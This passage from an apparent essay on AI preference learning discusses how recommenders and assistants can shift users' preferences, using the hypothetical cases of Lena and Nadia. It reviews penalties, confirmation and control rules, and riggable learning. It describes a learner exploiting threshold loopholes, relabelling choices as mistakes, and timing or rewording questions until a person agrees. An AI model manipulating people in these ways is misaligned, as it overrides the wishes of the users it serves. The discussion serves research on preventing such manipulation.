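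But the method doesn't penalise changing her tastes either. If the app sends notifications for some other reason, such as telling her about deliveries, they may still make her prefer scrolling. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be stable, so that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. We would need evidence to know whether Lena's liking for walks is that stable. They also note that experiments generally can't identify the quantities the method needs beyond a single time step, so the designer has to rely on a model of how Lena would have developed.

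### Limits on how far preferences may move

Another approach measures changes in preferences and penalises large ones. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on simulated users' choices to predict how a new recommender would change what the users liked. They compared the predicted preferences with two baselines, the users' initial preferences and the preferences users would develop if a recommender showed them items at random.

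| How the researchers judged what users chose | Without a penalty | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By users' current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the preferences they would develop with random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the recommender's score on users' current preferences by about 30%, but users' choices became much better by the other two standards. The researchers designed the simulation so that the recommender could gain by changing users, so the results don't indicate how often real recommenders do this. They accept that the method will penalise some harmless changes, because nobody can list every safe one in advance.

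Kanwal and Tran propose a limit that designers can adapt to the setting. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a reference policy, which is some other way of treating the person. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the system must satisfy

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

The number δ limits how far preferences may be from the reference at any one step, and B limits the total over the whole period.

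The choice of reference policy can separate Nadia's case from Lena's. Before the system acts, each values the new activity 2 points less than the old one, and afterwards 2 points more, so each has moved by 4 points. If the reference policy is to do nothing, a δ of 1 forbids both the lessons and the prompts, while a δ of 5 allows both, if B is large enough. But Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If a human teacher would have given Nadia the same love of the piano, the distance is zero and the assistant can book the lessons. The prompts are still 4 points away if the reference policy has no prompts.

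This gives the right verdicts, but only because the designer chose different references for the two cases. An app company could compare its prompts with a talkative friend who mentions everyone's holiday photos, and the distance might then be zero for Lena too. Kanwal and Tran point out that doing nothing isn't always the right reference either, in cases such as addiction. If Lena had been scrolling compulsively for years, a strict limit on changing her preferences would stop an assistant from helping her quit. The control rule works better here, because she can confirm that she wants the change.

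### Whether people's answers can be trusted

The confirmation rule assumes that people can step outside the context that influenced them, but they always answer in some other context. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants first read advice from AI advisors whose decisions, reasoning or both matched the participants' values. When they later chose advisors for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards advisors that recommended the decisions they favoured. A learner that had asked only after the first stage would have predicted the later choices less accurately.

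People may also fail to notice when they are being influenced. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which opinionated writing assistants changed what users wrote and what they thought afterwards, and a study in which users regarded some manipulative chatbot behaviour as ordinary help. Lena might tell the learner that she likes being reminded of her friends' posts, and mean it, because the reminders have already changed her view.

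In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who received AI advice personalised to their context said they felt more influenced than others did, but recognising the influence didn't appear to help them resist it. The researchers also detected no change in how participants rated the AI, so a designer can't assume that ratings will fall when a system influences people in this way.

Asking someone at two times can produce conflicting answers. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a woman with health problems tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. If hunger is the relevant context, the confirmation rule favours her earlier answer. But if she has recovered, or has decided that she'd rather enjoy her meals, her later answer may be better. The rule provides no way to tell a lapse from a change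 of mind, although asking her again after she has eaten would help.

### Partial control and relabelled mistakes

The control rule needs a definition of control. Carroll and colleagues, in their work on changing reward functions, count a system as influencing someone if it changes at all the probabilities of how that person's evaluations develop, compared with doing nothing. By that standard, an assistant that only reports the weather controls part of Lena's evening, because news of rain affects how much she enjoys the idea of a walk. The learner would then have to ask her about almost everything.

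A threshold reduces the number of questions but creates a loophole. Suppose a feature counts as controlled only if the learner can change its probability by at least five percentage points. A learner that can make each of 20 cues four points more likely controls none of them by this definition. It can still give Lena an average of 0.8 extra cues a day. Designers could limit the total change instead, as Kanwal and Tran do with B, but they would still have to decide how to add up cues of different kinds.

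Even with a perfect definition, the learner could still treat Lena's walks as mistakes, perhaps by assuming that she forgets about her friends. The excuse would then be in its bias model instead of in the outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider giving the learner a fixed list of known human biases, which would rule out this excuse if "forgetting to scroll" weren't on it, but they worry that such a list will omit important biases. A learner that finds biases for itself needs some limit on what can count as one.

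The control rule can supply part of that limit if it also covers claims about mistakes. Before treating Lena's walks as errors for prompts to correct, the learner would have to ask her, at a time without prompts, whether she had overlooked something she would have wanted to know. If she says no, it can't treat the walks as errors. The rule would still allow useful reminders, since someone who forgot a friend's birthday will usually agree that they would have wanted to know.

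### Combining the rules

If the confirmation rule covers every distinction, the control rule adds nothing, because the learner has to ask about every one anyway. Even a small shop would have far too many pairs of outcomes to ask about. The control rule reduces the number of questions, but it doesn't limit distinctions that somebody else controls, such as Herb's.

A better combination applies the simplicity penalty to features the learner can't change and asks the person about features it can change. The learner should also ask before adopting any gerrymandered distinction, no matter how many of the person's choices it would explain. The learner then accepts Maurice's dislike of cowardice without asking him. The assistant that orders the guest's fruit asks the guest, who confirms the distinction. After Herb's third cycle, the learner asks him about Fiat at breakfast instead of accepting his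 distinction. Lena rejects the claim about the prompts, and Nadia's case is the only one the learner still gets wrong.

The learner can also choose the wording of its question, wait until Lena is tired or repeat the question until she agrees, so the control rule should apply to her answer as well. Following Armstrong and colleagues, the learner would count the answer she would have given without its influence. In practice, a separate organisation could ask her before the app first sends a prompt, using wording that the learner can't change.

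This protection makes Nadia's case harder. If only answers free of the assistant's influence count, her gladness a year later doesn't count, because the lessons produced it. Armstrong and colleagues recognise the general problem, saying that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging have to settle a great deal in advance. People who later come to value something new would then have no way to tell the system.

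A cooling-off period would be less strict. The assistant could stop the lessons for two months, and somebody else could then ask Nadia whether she was glad she had taken them. If the prompts stopped for two months, Lena would probably go back to walking and say she preferred it. But this test only separates lasting changes from temporary ones. If a system permanently turned someone into a conspiracy theorist, they would still approve of the change after two months.

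### When the comparison stays unknown

An evening of playing after the lessons is worth 3 + c to Nadia, where c is the earlier constant, and an evening of television without them is worth 2. The assistant should book the lessons only if c is above −1, so it doesn't need to know the exact value of c. If evidence placed c between 0 and 2, every possible value would favour the lessons. If Lena's answers placed her own c between −4 and −2, every possible value would count against the prompts.

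Asking is worthwhile if the answer could change what the assistant does. Suppose it thinks c is equally likely to be 0 or −2, so that the lessons would make an evening either 1 point better or 1 point worse. If it doesn't ask, booking the lessons has an expected gain of zero. With a reliable answer, it would book them only if they would make the evening better, for an expected gain of 0.5 points. It should therefore ask if the time and annoyance to Nadia amount to less than 0.5 points.

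Nadia can't answer, but other people might. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system could learn how people in each cognitive state evaluate things by studying many people currently in that state. The assistant could ask adults who took up the piano late, including some who gave it up. Their answers wouldn't determine c exactly, because their scores and Nadia's may not be on the same scale, but it would still matter whether nearly all were glad they had started or half regretted it.

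Until it knows more, the learner could take only actions that are improvements under every reward function that fits the person's choices. For example, it can suggest a prettier route when Lena goes for a walk, whatever the value of c. But the designer first has to exclude the reversed reward functions that Armstrong and Mindermann described. These also fit her choices, and even the prettier route is worse under them, so leaving them in would prevent the learner from doing anything.

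Under ParetoUD, by contrast, each cognitive state compares a plan with inaction on its own scale, so c cancels out. If Nadia's earlier self rates every evening of playing at 0 and every evening of television at 2, ParetoUD rejects the lessons whatever the value of c. Under the agreement rule, evidence that c is above −1 would be enough to approve them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when ParetoUD allows only inaction, designers should reconsider whether to build the system.

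If the reward functions disagree, the learner can keep to a baseline, but it should then prefer actions that leave people's options open. Kanwal and Tran recommend this whenever a system is unsure what someone wants. For Nadia, the assistant could book one lesson instead of ten and let her decide whether to continue. One evening is unlikely to change her tastes much, she can go back to television the following Thursday, and she will know more about what she is choosing.

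A trial is riskier for Lena, because a few prompts are enough to make her prefer scrolling. If the app stopped sending them to see whether she went back to walking, it might find out too late that she doesn't. The learner should therefore ask her before sending the first prompt, and send none if she can't decide.
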